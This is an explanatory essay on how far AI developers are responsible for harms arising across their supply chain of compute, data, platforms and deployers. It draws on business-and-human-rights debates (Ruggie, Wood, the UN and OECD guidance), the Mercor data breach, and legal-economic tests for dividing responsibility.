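# How far an AI developer is responsible for the safety of shared compute, data and infrastructure

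## Which resources does an AI developer share, and what can it be responsible for?

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models. Large developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Training means running a very large number of calculations over text, images and other data to adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its output is useful. Few developers own everything they need. Most rent computers in data centres they don't own, gather data that other people wrote, and reach many of their customers through another company's sales platform. Someone may break into the rented data centre, a data contractor may deliver faulty work, or a hospital may act on a wrong answer from the model. How far the developer should answer for such failures is an open question in ethics, law and the companies' own policies.

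*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines the AI supply chain as a network of organisations whose relationships matter for developing or using AI. An organisation that supplies something another needs for its AI work is upstream of it, and the receiver is downstream. An organisation can be both upstream and downstream of another. Google, for example, is upstream of Anthropic when it rents computing power to Anthropic, and downstream when it sells Anthropic's Claude models to its own cloud customers. It also invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Loops like this are common, so the paper maps a network rather than a line.

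### From the chip factory to the user

| Layer | Usual owner | How the developer gets the use of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | The cloud company or investor that bought them from a designer such as NVIDIA | Rents or leases; the richest developers buy, and some design their own |
| Power | Utilities and power-plant operators | Draws on it through the data centre; now and then buys generators |
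| Data centres | Cloud companies, property developers, investment funds | Rents, unless it is itself a cloud giant |
| Data | Website owners, publishers, contractors, users | Scrapes, licenses, buys, or generates its own |
| Model | The developer | Owns |
| Platform | Cloud companies, app stores, hosting sites | Sells through it for a fee |
| Application | Software firms, sometimes the developer | Supplies the model inside it |

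A developer may depend on a chip factory it never deals with. Anthropic leases $161.2 billion of equipment from the chip company Broadcom and has warned investors that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could not always meet demand, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

AI developers usually pay for power as part of their data centre rent, but that is changing a little. *How AI is powered* (Better Data Center Project, 2026) estimates that on-site gas plants will supply about a quarter of the power, some 2.5 gigawatts, at data centres under contract to Anthropic. Anthropic has also paid $3.4 billion for commitments on gas generators of its own. A developer that buys generators takes on part of the power supply itself.

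A company that is "building a data centre" may own the whole site, rent an empty building and fill it with its own machines, or rent computing that someone else owns and runs (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)*). Cost pushes companies towards renting. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts a one-gigawatt AI campus at about $41 billion, and finds that leases and joint ventures increasingly separate those who use the computers from those who own them. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have the money to build. *Future in motion* (Muppidi and Huang) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have to rely on others, and that Anthropic has signed dozens of contracts worth $895.4 billion through 2045, most of which it cannot back out of. But even Google, which designs chips and owns data centres, has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million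 a month to use roughly 110,000 NVIDIA chips, according to *Why Google's SpaceX deal signals the rise of the AI compute landlord* (Business Standard).

A developer that rents its data centres can still determine how much its landlords build. OpenAI rents its campus in Abilene, Texas, through an arrangement with the cloud company Oracle and the data-centre builder Crusoe. According to Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026), OpenAI and Oracle dropped nearly a gigawatt of planned expansion when OpenAI's cash forecasts shifted.

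Ownership is most mixed in the data layer. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl (a free archive of web pages), datasets from the hosting sites GitHub and Hugging Face, commercially licensed material, private datasets from unnamed third parties, pages that Anthropic's own crawler collected, conversations from users who allowed it, printed texts, and synthetic data (the output of other AI models). Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records that the company also used data-labelling services and paid contractors for earlier Claude models. In labelling, people mark examples as right or wrong, or say which of two answers is better, and the model learns from their marks.

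The model is the one layer that the developer plainly owns. Open-weight models are an exception, because the developer publishes the parameters and anyone can download and run them without the developer's involvement.

Users often reach a model through a platform. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can choose Claude from a catalogue in their existing cloud accounts; the cloud company bills them, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) calculates that the fee was about 16 cents on the dollar in 2025. Anthropic still sets the price, delivers the service and contracts directly with the customer, so a developer can sell through a platform and keep a direct relationship with the buyer.

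The application comes last and is the product that people use directly. A software firm typically builds it around someone else's model, and a deployer, such as a bank or a hospital, uses it under its own authority. Its output can affect people who have never used it.

### Contracts, markets and open resources

The developer shares all these resources in some way, but its relationships to a landlord, a commodity market and the public web all differ.

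When a developer gets a resource under contract, such as a rented cluster of chips, it knows who the supplier is. It can ask the supplier to meet security standards, allow inspections and warn it promptly of incidents, and it can refuse to sign or renew the contract. Whether the supplier agrees depends on which side needs the other more.

An AI developer is one of many buyers in the markets for electricity and memory chips, and it affects others mostly through prices and the quantity available. The US Energy Information Administration has warned that demand from data centres could raise electricity prices by as much as 79% in parts of Texas by 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Hyperscale Data Centers to Reach 67% of Global Capacity by 2031* (2026). No single developer would cause that increase on its own, and the households paying it have no contract with any of the developers.

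The public web and open-source software are open to all, but they still have owners. Every page has an author or publisher, and most open-source programs have maintainers, often volunteers. There is no seller, so the developer copies the material without negotiating and without any promise that it is sound. Website owners can object with a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. Anthropic states that its crawler respects these instructions "where appropriate".

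Some resources move between these groups. A developer can rent compute for years under a negotiated contract or by the hour at the going rate. An hour on one of NVIDIA's most advanced chips cost $4.08 in April 2026, up from $2.75 two months earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, and the cloud company CoreWeave had begun asking smaller customers to commit for three years. A small developer that signs such a contract has very little say over its terms.

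### Four senses of "responsible"

People who argue over who is responsible for an AI failure often mean different things by "responsible". In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish four senses of the word, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. They assume that an AI system cannot bear blame or legal liability, so they always trace responsibility back to people and institutions.

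A party can be responsible in the sense of having caused a harm, even if it was not the only or main cause. Porter and colleagues suggest a test that lawyers call NESS, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. A chip factory and a power station would pass this test for nearly everything a model does, so causation alone cannot set a useful limit on responsibility.

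A party must meet further conditions to deserve blame. It must have been a cause of what happened, and it must have been able to choose otherwise and to foresee the consequences. It must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people ordinarily expect from one another.

The law determines who owes compensation for harm. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a negligence claim succeeds if the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a harm that the duty was meant to cover. Other rules can require payment from someone who was not at fault. Under strict liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product however careful it was, and under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit.

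A duty to prevent future harm comes with a role and exists before anything has gone wrong. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) gives the examples of a ship's captain, who is responsible for what happens on board, and a parent, who is responsible for how a child behaves, whether or not they caused it. Porter and colleagues say such a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the means available, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. Claude Opus 5 was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words), for example, so its developer could not fulfil a duty to have staff read all the training text.

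An example shows how the four kinds of responsibility differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. Suppose that gas had leaked from a defective boiler. The person at the switch caused the explosion but deserves no blame for it. The boiler's manufacturer may owe compensation even if it took every reasonable care. A passer-by who smelled gas an hour earlier and didn't bother to report it deserves some blame, but would rarely have to pay under common law, because a stranger generally has no legal duty to step in. The owner of another building with the same boiler did not cause the explosion and owes no compensation, but has a duty to get the boiler checked after hearing what happened.

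### A hospital, a software firm and a developer

The same separation is harder when half a dozen organisations have worked on one product. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a health-care app that summarises doctors' visits, and a similar hypothetical case adds the other layers.

A developer trains a language model on a cluster that it rents from a compute provider. It buys labelled data from a contractor, whose workers mark which summaries of a conversation are good, and scrapes the web for the rest. It then sells the model through a cloud company's catalogue. A software firm finds it there, trains it further on medical records, and builds a product that turns recorded consultations into notes. A hospital buys the product. A note leaves out a patient's allergy to penicillin, a doctor relies on the note, and the patient is harmed.

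| Party | Contract with the developer? | How the omission could have started there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute provider | Yes | Weak security let an intruder tamper with the model |
| Labelling contractor | Yes | Hurried workers preferred short summaries to complete ones |
| Website owners | No | Pages contained sloppy or false medical notes |
| Cloud catalogue | Yes | It went on offering a version with a known fault |
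| Software firm | Yes, through the catalogue | Its further training made the model worse at recording allergies |
| Hospital | No | It gave doctors no time to check the notes |

The fault may also lie with the developer, or with no single party. A model cannot be separated into its ingredients, and Hopkins and colleagues compare it to a blended soup. They also describe interactions that a firm cannot see because they occur among suppliers further up the chain. If the software firm's medical records overlap with data the developer had already used, the model may be overconfident about those cases, and neither company would know to check. Control is also divided, so when the developer updates its model, the software firm may be unable to undo the effects on its own product.

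Knowledge follows the same pattern. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers know their models' limitations and typical failures but not how customers will use them, while users know their own work but may never hear of those failures. In the example, the developer may know that the model drops details from long conversations, and the hospital knows that a patient's allergy must not be one of them.

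The doctor is probably the person most exposed to liability. Porter and colleagues describe clinicians as potential "liability sinks" because they come last in the chain, are often the easiest to sue, and are the final safeguard everyone upstream has counted on. Something similar happened after an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Only the safety driver, who had been negligent, bore criminal liability, although investigators had documented serious engineering failures at Uber.

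Control is the most familiar reason for assigning responsibility to parties further up the supply chain. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), recording a downstream firm as the owner of a finished system does not make that firm responsible for layers it cannot control. But the developer's responsibility is limited for the same reason, since it does not run the hospital's wards or the contractor's office. Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible and add the others according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. Different parties can rank highest on different measures. The developer contributed the model, the contractor may have known how rushed the labelling was, the software firm controlled the last round of training, and the hospital could most easily have caught the mistake. This leaves open where the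 developer's duty stops and what determines that point.

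## Does influence over another company create a duty to use it?

Clothing brands and mining companies faced this question before AI developers did. A brand may buy shirts from a factory it doesn't run, and the factory may cheat its workers. A mining company may hire guards from another firm, and the guards may shoot a protester. Specialists in business and human rights have argued for a quarter of a century about whether the company paying them should have stepped in, and the standards that governments now recommend to AI developers come from that debate.

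### Circles of responsibility

In 2000 the United Nations Global Compact, a programme whose member companies sign up to ten principles of responsible conduct, said that a company should support human rights within its "sphere of influence". The sphere was usually drawn as a set of concentric circles, with employees in the middle, then suppliers, the marketplace, the community and governments. A company's influence, and so presumably its responsibility, shrank with each circle. On this model an AI developer would owe most to its own staff, less to its data contractors' workers, and less again to people who live beside the data centres it rents.

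John Ruggie, the main drafter of the Global Compact, surveyed the Fortune Global 500, a list of the world's largest firms. Ruggie's *Clarifying the Concepts of “Sphere of influence” and “Complicity”* (2008) reports that the companies that replied already ranked their obligations in roughly the order of the circles, except that mining and oil companies put communities ahead of suppliers.

The idea ran into trouble when a UN body tried to turn it into law. Its 2003 draft norms would have obliged companies to protect and promote human rights within their spheres of influence. The law professor Stepan Wood (2012) notes in *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility* that these duties were much like a state's, so their limits depended mostly on the word "influence". The UN's human rights commission received the draft coolly. In 2005 it asked for a special representative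 to clarify what "sphere of influence" meant, and Ruggie was appointed.

### Ruggie's objections

Ruggie concluded that the sphere of influence was a helpful metaphor but a poor way to decide what a company must do. His main complaint was that "influence" can mean either impact, where a company's own activities or relationships cause harm, or leverage, the company's ability to sway someone else who is causing harm or could prevent it. The sphere mixes the two. It includes a village because a mine may poison its water, and a government because the mine's owners may be able to sway a minister. An AI developer has an impact on its users if its chatbot leaks private messages, and it has leverage over a cloud company if it is that company's biggest customer. Ruggie held that a company is always responsible for its impact, but for its leverage only in particular circumstances.

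Ruggie also thought that a duty based on leverage reverses the principle that "ought implies can". Philosophers commonly accept this principle, which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If leverage alone created duties, "can" would imply "ought", and a company would be responsible for every abuse it could do something about, including those it had no part in. Ruggie was happy for companies to use their leverage voluntarily, but he did not want to oblige them to, especially when dealing with governments.

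Such a duty would also invite manipulation. A government that expects a rich company to give in to public pressure and pay for a clinic has a reason not to build one. A contractor could likewise skimp on security in the hope that its largest customer would pay for it.

Some UN officials had tried to define the sphere of influence more precisely in terms of "proximity", which could be political, contractual, economic or geographic. Ruggie found this no clearer, because political proximity is hard to define and physical distance can mislead. For example, an internet company that mishandles personal data can endanger people on the other side of the world.

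He considered replacing influence with control or causation and rejected both as too narrow. Under a control test, a company could ignore any supplier it did not legally control. This test would be especially lenient towards AI developers, which own few of their suppliers. A causation test would excuse a company that had contributed to an abuse without directly causing it.

Ruggie proposed due diligence instead, a continuing process of finding, preventing and addressing harm. A company should look at the problems in the countries where it works, the effects of its own activities, and whether it might contribute to abuse through its relationships with partners, suppliers and others. How closely it must look depends on the circumstances.

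### Wood's defence of leverage

Wood agrees with Ruggie that the circles should be dropped and that power alone creates no duty. A prosperous Canadian company with no business in Cambodia does not become responsible for Cambodian children just because it could afford to help them. But he thinks Ruggie rejected too much. He separates impact from leverage, and a duty to avoid harm from a duty to do good, which gives four possible responsibilities.

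| | Avoiding harm | Doing good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Through impact | Don't contribute to harm, directly or through relationships | Contribute to good results, directly or through relationships |
| Through leverage | Use influence to prevent or reduce harm by others, even without having contributed to it | Use influence to increase the good that others do |

Ruggie accepted that companies have a duty to avoid harmful impact, later left a little room for a duty to use leverage against harm, and treated doing good as optional. Wood defends four duties: to avoid harmful impact, to use leverage against harm by others, to do good directly, and to do good through leverage. He argues only briefly for the last two. When a developer's supplier puts people at risk, the dispute is over whether the developer has a duty to use its leverage to reduce that risk.

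He begins by arguing that impact is too narrow a basis for responsibility. It is easy to hold a company responsible if its insistence on low prices leads a supplier to demand unpaid overtime. But many harms result from long chains of decisions in which nobody can separate one firm's contribution from another's. If responsibility requires an identifiable contribution, nobody is responsible for those harms.

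Wood then points out that people often have duties without having contributed to the problem. A passer-by who can easily pull a drowning child out of a pond should do so, although they did not push the child in. Here ability is part of what creates the duty, since a person who cannot swim has no duty to dive in. Because this duty falls on complete strangers, it covers only emergencies and small sacrifices. Wood's step is to say that where a company already has a tie to the people involved, there are fewer candidates for the duty, and it is fair to ask more of each of them in less desperate cases. He sets four conditions:

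1. The company has a morally significant connection to the situation. It may have a relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer, or its products may be closely related to the interest under threat. A glue manufacturer has more reason than other companies to act when children sniff glue.
2. It can make an appreciable difference, alone or with others. Wood discusses a case in which customers in a bar watched a rape. Even if none of them could have stopped it alone, each had a duty to try to get the others to act.
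3. It can do so at an acceptable cost. The cost should be modest, but a company with a closer connection or more ability can be expected to bear more.
4. The threat to someone's human rights is substantial, though it need not be a matter of life and death.

A company that meets these conditions has a duty to make a reasonable effort, but not to guarantee the result. The duty can be stronger or weaker. By contrast, Wood holds that a company that is itself causing harm must stop, even if stopping puts it out of business.

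Ruggie is right that capacity is a bad measure of duty on its own. Wood himself borrows the philosopher Tom Sorell's argument that if duties depended on wealth, a large firm could escape them by losing money, and a struggling small firm could neglect its workers' safety without blame. Wood is right that a company can still have a duty to act when it didn't contribute to the harm. He is less convincing when he says Ruggie overstated the danger of manipulation. He relies on the required connection to stop companies from becoming substitute governments. That may work against governments, but a supplier is always connected to its customers, so the requirement doesn't discourage it from leaving its security for them to fix.

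Wood's conditions also depend on words such as "significant", "appreciable", "modest" and "substantial". He replies that words like these work well enough in negligence law and environmental assessment, and that any line will be partly arbitrary. But judges have defined "reasonable care" through many cases, whereas a company applying Wood's test would judge its own costs. He doesn't say how to weigh the conditions against each other or how to measure leverage, and he sets aside how several companies should share a duty. The connection condition is even looser for general-purpose AI. Glue has one notorious misuse, but a model that writes, programs and gives advice is relevant to almost any interest a person has.

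### The 2011 settlement

The two positions moved closer together in the standards that followed. In 2009 the International Organization for Standardization was drafting ISO 26000, a guide to social responsibility. Under that year's draft, organisations with more leverage had more responsibility. According to Wood, Ruggie wrote to the drafters in November 2009 to object, and they rewrote the main clauses with his team. Under the final guide, an organisation does not always have to use its influence just because it can, though a passage on labour practices still links high influence to high responsibility.

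Ruggie later partly conceded the point in the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which he wrote and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The principles cover harm that a company did not contribute to, if one of its business relationships directly links the harm to its operations, products or services. The examples below apply the three kinds of involvement to an AI developer.

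| The company's involvement | Example | What it should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It causes the harm | A developer's chatbot reveals users' private data | Stop or prevent the harm, and help to put it right |
| It contributes to the harm | A developer's deadlines lead a contractor to force overtime on its workers | Stop its own contribution, use its leverage to reduce what remains, and help to put right the harm |
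| It is directly linked to the harm | A contractor mistreats the workers who label a developer's data, with no encouragement from the developer | Use its leverage, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider leaving if that fails |

Wood reads the duty of a directly linked company as a modest form of leverage-based responsibility, because a company that did not contribute to the harm can only be answerable for how it uses its influence. But Wood holds that a company with no ability to help has no duty, whereas under the Guiding Principles the link itself creates the duty, and leverage affects only what the company should do about it. A small developer with almost no influence over its cloud provider would have little or no duty on Wood's account. Under the Guiding Principles, it should look for ways to gain influence, such as joining with other customers, and if that fails, consider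 switching providers.

Ending a business relationship can also do harm, so a company should first assess who would be hurt. The choice is hardest when the relationship is "crucial", meaning that it provides something essential for which no reasonable alternative exists. The worse the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change. While the relationship continues, the company should be able to show that it is still trying to stop the abuse, and it should accept the financial, legal and reputational consequences of staying.

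The Guiding Principles do not define a "direct link". Wood worries that the phrase might leave out a supplier's supplier. That reading is hard to reconcile with the official commentary, which counts everyone in a company's value chain among its business relationships. But a developer can't investigate everyone in that chain, so the United Nations advises starting where the risk of serious harm is greatest. The Guiding Principles describe how companies are expected to act and leave legal liability to national law.

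### The OECD's guidance for AI

In February 2026 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, applied this scheme to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The guidance is voluntary, but governments have committed to promote the framework behind it, and under that framework anyone can complain about a company to a National Contact Point. These offices offer mediation and must publish a statement at the end of the process.

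The OECD sorts companies into three groups by what they do. The first group supplies inputs (data, labelling, code, money, computing or chips) and includes app stores. The second group, which includes developers, designs, builds, tests, deploys and operates AI systems. The third group is companies that use AI in their own business, such as banks and manufacturers. One company can belong to several groups, as Google does. The guidance does not cover mining or making hardware components, which the OECD deals with elsewhere.

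The OECD asks input suppliers to find out which of their customers develop AI and what kinds of systems they are building. If a customer looks high-risk, the supplier should ask which dangers it has identified and what it is doing about them, and press it to do more where necessary. A compute provider and the developer renting from it should therefore check on each other.

Developers should keep a register of their AI systems, check the quality of their training data, and look for labour abuses in labelling and for private or copyrighted material in the data they collect. They should secure their models against theft, guard against insider threats, and monitor systems after release. They should also consider whether their own purchasing makes it harder for suppliers to act responsibly, since demanding the lowest price and a short deadline for labelling may contribute to a contractor's poor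 practices.

A company contributes to a harm only if it played a substantial part in it. The OECD illustrates this with a firm that sells software for monitoring workers, which can flag negative remarks about the employer. One customer has a record of illegal union-busting and uses the software to identify organisers to fire. The seller has contributed to this harm because the product's intended use was likely to cause harm, the product lacked safeguards, and the customer's history was a warning. Another customer, a university, gets access to the software for a study of productivity but secretly monitors its own staff. The seller has not contributed to that harm because it had no particular reason to expect it.

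The OECD gives more practical advice on leverage than Ruggie or Wood. A company can write its expectations into contracts, make long-term orders depend on good conduct, complain to the other company's senior managers or board, raise the problem with regulators, or warn that it may leave. After selling a product, it can withhold updates or other services the product needs to run. A company with too little leverage can offer training and support, or act together with other customers as far as competition law allows. The OECD also suggests concentrating on "control points", the few companies that many others depend on, such as chip makers and the developers of large general-purpose models. If a buyer confirms that these companies do their own due diligence, it does not have to examine every supplier behind them.

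Ending a relationship is a last resort, for when attempts to fix the problem have failed, a fix isn't feasible, or the harm is very severe. A company can also suspend the relationship while the problem is being fixed. The OECD concedes that leaving may be impossible where there are only a few suppliers, such as chip makers and general-purpose AI developers. A company that has to stay should keep monitoring, revisit the decision when circumstances change, and consider explaining its reasons in public. This concession is realistic, but it makes the advice weakest against the most powerful suppliers.

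OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that lobbied for a stronger text, welcomed the application of due diligence to the whole chain and the emphasis on consulting the people affected. Its *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* criticises the guidance for lacking a proper list of AI's harms to people and the environment, for not mentioning repressive governments as users of AI, and for only hinting at the gaps in other AI standards on consultation and remedy. The OECD deliberately kept its account of risks general so that it would not date, but this leaves companies to work out for themselves which harms count. The guidance's only worked example about a data-labelling supplier, for instance, concerns the workers' mental health rather than the security of their data.

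### An insecure labelling contractor

Suppose a labelling contractor keeps thousands of workers' passport scans and an AI developer's labelling instructions on a server that former staff can still log in to. One of the developer's engineers learns of this before anyone has stolen anything.

An intruder could steal passport scans, which would expose the workers to fraud, or steal instructions, which would reveal the developer's trade secrets. An intruder could also tamper with labels, which could make the model unsafe. That harm would reach the public through the developer's own product, so the developer could hardly disclaim responsibility for it. The human rights standards have little bearing on trade secrets. Under the United Nations principles, however, due diligence must cover risks to people's rights as well as risks to the company, and here those people include the workers.

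On the sphere-of-influence view, the contractor is in the circle next to the developer's own employees, so the developer has a fairly strong duty, and a large developer has a stronger one. The view doesn't specify what the developer should do. It also places the volunteers who maintain the contractor's software in a distant circle, even though an intruder may well get in through that software.

Under Ruggie's 2008 report, the developer should look first at its own conduct. If it demanded the passport scans, or paid the contractor too little to afford decent security, it may be contributing to the risk and has to change that conduct. Otherwise, it should still examine the contractor's record and make sure the relationship doesn't involve it in an abuse. But the developer has no duty merely because the contractor would obey a large customer, and it is less clear what a blameless developer owes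 the workers.

Wood takes a firmer view, under which the developer must make a reasonable effort to get the server secured, whether or not it helped create the problem. The contractor is a direct supplier, the workers are producing the developer's data, identity theft is a substantial threat, and an email insisting on better access controls would take almost no time or money. If the contractor refuses, the developer may have to do more, such as approaching the contractor's other customers. A ten-person start-up that once bought a small dataset would have a much weaker duty.

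Under the UN and OECD standards, the developer is directly linked to the risk. It should agree a repair plan with a deadline, make future orders depend on it, and perhaps suspend the work in the meantime. In the OECD's labelling example, a company that keeps buying from a supplier and does nothing about a known problem may, over time, go from being linked to the harm to contributing to it. The developer's position therefore starts to get worse once its engineer learns of the problem.

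In a similar case in March 2026, hackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects applications to AI services. The attack reached Mercor, a company valued at $10 billion that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports that the stolen material appears to include identity documents and recordings of workers' faces and voices. Meta paused all its work with Mercor. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI investigated but had not paused its projects by early April.

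The UN and OECD standards allow a customer to suspend a relationship or to continue it while pressing for repairs, so either response could satisfy them. Mercor is hard to call "crucial" in the UN sense, since Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* names Surge AI and Turing as firms in the same business, though a particular group of experts might be difficult to replace. What the customers asked Mercor to do matters more. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* suggests Meta was probably more worried about its training methods than about the workers. A pause that protects only trade secrets does not help people whose documents have already been taken, and they may lose paid work because of it.

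By late April, workers had brought at least seven class actions against Mercor, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). The workers object to the breach and to how Mercor monitored them and collected and shared their data. Under the OECD's guidance, a customer that had no part in those practices should press Mercor to compensate the workers. A customer that had asked for the monitoring might have contributed to the harm, and would then owe the workers a remedy itself.

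## How should responsibility be divided among several contributors?

Mercor had at least three large customers, and each could have pressed it to improve its security before the breach. Even if they all had a duty to do so, someone still had to decide which would inspect the servers and who would pay. The same problem arises between companies at different points in a supply chain, where one may know about a danger and another may be able to fix it.

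Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes dividing duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. He uses these criteria mainly to assign tasks before anything goes wrong, but he expects courts to consider control and foreseeability when they decide who pays for harm.

### Control

It makes little sense to hold a party responsible for part of a system it can't change. Carmakers answer for the design of their cars because they control it. An AI developer chooses the model's architecture, selects the training data and builds in safeguards, so Teichmann holds it responsible for those. A hospital decides which staff use a product and whether anyone checks its output. The developer can't supervise that use on every ward, so the hospital is responsible for it.

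Open-weight models are a hard case. A developer that publishes its parameters can no longer correct or withdraw downloaded copies, and EU law relaxes some of its duties. Teichmann finds this reasonable, because the developer could not carry out those duties anyway, and the burden passes to whoever deploys the model. But the developer chose to give up control, and if losing control always ended a duty, a developer could escape responsibility for a dangerous model by releasing it irrevocably. It makes more sense to base responsibility on the control a party had when it made its decision, which for the developer includes the ability to test the model before release.

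Control can also be weaker than it looks. A doctor may be free to overrule an AI tool but seldom notice when it is wrong. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people came to rely more on tools that gave them direct answers. When such a tool later made mistakes, they were less able to spot even obvious ones. A company that designs a tool to work this way has taken over some of the control the doctor appears to have.

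### Foreseeability

People can only take precautions against dangers they have some reason to expect. Teichmann therefore makes developers responsible for general dangers, such as a language model's tendency to produce disinformation or its usefulness for writing malware. Deployers are responsible for dangers specific to their setting. A hospital can foresee that doctors will rely too heavily on a diagnostic tool, and an employer that uses an AI tool to screen job applicants should check the tool for discrimination.

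*Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, summarises responses to a public consultation. Some respondents favoured placing responsibility on developers because of their privileged knowledge, and others on deployers because some risks appear only in use. The agency concluded that developers should tell deployers about intended uses, and deployers should report back on what happens in practice.

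A company can avoid foreseeing a problem by not looking for it, so the usual remedy is to ask what it should have known. The political theorist Dennis Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he adds that an executive can be responsible without having foreseen the exact mistake, as long as mistakes of that kind were likely. A developer that sets a labelling contractor impossible deadlines should expect careless labels, even if it can't predict which ones will be wrong.

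Reed and colleagues point out that when one regulator requires a company to monitor its AI system, the results become written evidence of what the company knew, which other regulators can use against it. A diligent company may then be worse off than one that never checked, unless regulators treat a failure to check at least as severely.

Foreseeability also conflicts with control when the contributor that expects a failure can't fix it. The hospital may expect the product to miss an allergy now and then, but it can't retrain the model. Someone has to warn the developer, which can retrain it.

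### Benefit

If a company keeps the profits from a risky activity and leaves the losses to others, it will take too many risks. Teichmann therefore argues that a bank that saves money by automating its credit decisions should spend some of the savings on checking those decisions. He calls this "polluter pays" logic, although that principle normally charges whoever caused the pollution, whether or not they profited from it. If developers carried every duty, the bank might use the system recklessly on the grounds that the developer had certified it.

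The argument is strongest where a company gains from the errors. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a lawsuit against the US health insurer UnitedHealth over an AI tool called nH Predict. The suit alleges that the tool denied care that physicians had approved, and that UnitedHealth knew the tool was wrong 90% of the time but counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every coverage decision and used the tool only as a guide. If the allegations are true, the insurer had no financial reason to correct the mistakes.

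Benefit can be a poor guide to who should do the safety work. Volunteers who maintain a free software library may earn nothing from it, so by that standard they would have no responsibility, yet they can often repair it fastest. A compute provider earns rent whether a model is dangerous or safe, and it may be unable to tell which it is. Benefit is more useful for deciding who should pay. For example, companies that profit from the library could fund the volunteers' security work.

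### Capability

A duty achieves nothing if its holder can't carry it out. Suppose a language model sometimes repeats personal information from its training data. The developer can change the training or filter the output, but a hospital that only uses the model can't do either. The hospital can test the product on its own patients' records, which no developer could do for every customer. Teichmann would also ask less of small firms. A small company that adapts an open model for a niche might only have to document the model's limits and test it for that use, while the original developer makes the more fundamental repairs.

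A faulty product harms a patient just as much when it comes from a ten-person company. If small firms were held to a lower safety standard, a large firm could let a small one sell its riskiest products. And if skill creates duties, a company that hires a good security team takes on work that a careless rival avoids. Ruggie raised a similar objection to duties based on leverage. It would be better to reduce the paperwork for small firms but hold them to the same safety standard, so that a firm that can't make a product safe doesn't sell it.

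Teichmann believes that the four criteria together prevent anyone from being overburdened or shifting the blame. This is optimistic, because he gives no general rule for cases where the criteria conflict. When it is unclear whether the original developer or a firm that retrained the model should fix a fault, he suggests asking who controls that aspect of the model and can repair it. Putting control and capability first is sensible for repairs, but it doesn't help decide who should compensate a person already harmed.

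### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply?

Economists who study law often prefer a single test, which assigns the cost of an accident to the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. That party will then take any precaution that costs less than the accidents it prevents. The test is one way to meet the goal that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi set for the law in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which was to minimise the cost of accidents plus the cost of avoiding them. It would matter less who was liable if bargaining were free, because the others could pay the cheapest avoider to act, but a hospital, for example, is unlikely to strike a deal with a labelling contractor it has never heard of.

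Suppose that 100 hospitals use the note-taking product and that missed allergies do $1 million of harm a year. Any of these precautions would prevent all of it:

| Who acts | Precaution | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Buy better labels and retrain the model | $400,000 |
| Software firm | Compare each note with the allergy list in the patient's record | $50,000 |
| Hospitals | Pay staff to reread every note | $3 million ($30,000 each) |

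The software firm should bear the loss under this test, even if the fault began with the labels.

Negligence law often uses a related test named after the American judge Learned Hand. A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden (*B*) is smaller than the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*), or *B* < *P* × *L*. The expected loss here is $1 million across all the hospitals. If nobody acts, the developer and the software firm are both careless, because each could have prevented that loss for less. A single hospital is not, since it would have to spend $30,000 to prevent an expected loss of $10,000. Several parties, or none, can be at fault under Hand's test, whereas Calabresi's is used to identify the one best placed to act.

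In practice, nobody has such neat figures. The cheapest avoider may also be the victim. An allergy bracelet costs a few dollars, but few people would conclude that patients should bear the cost of a product's mistakes because they could have worn one. The test also works badly when safety depends on several precautions at once, since a doctor and an automatic check may each catch errors that the other misses.

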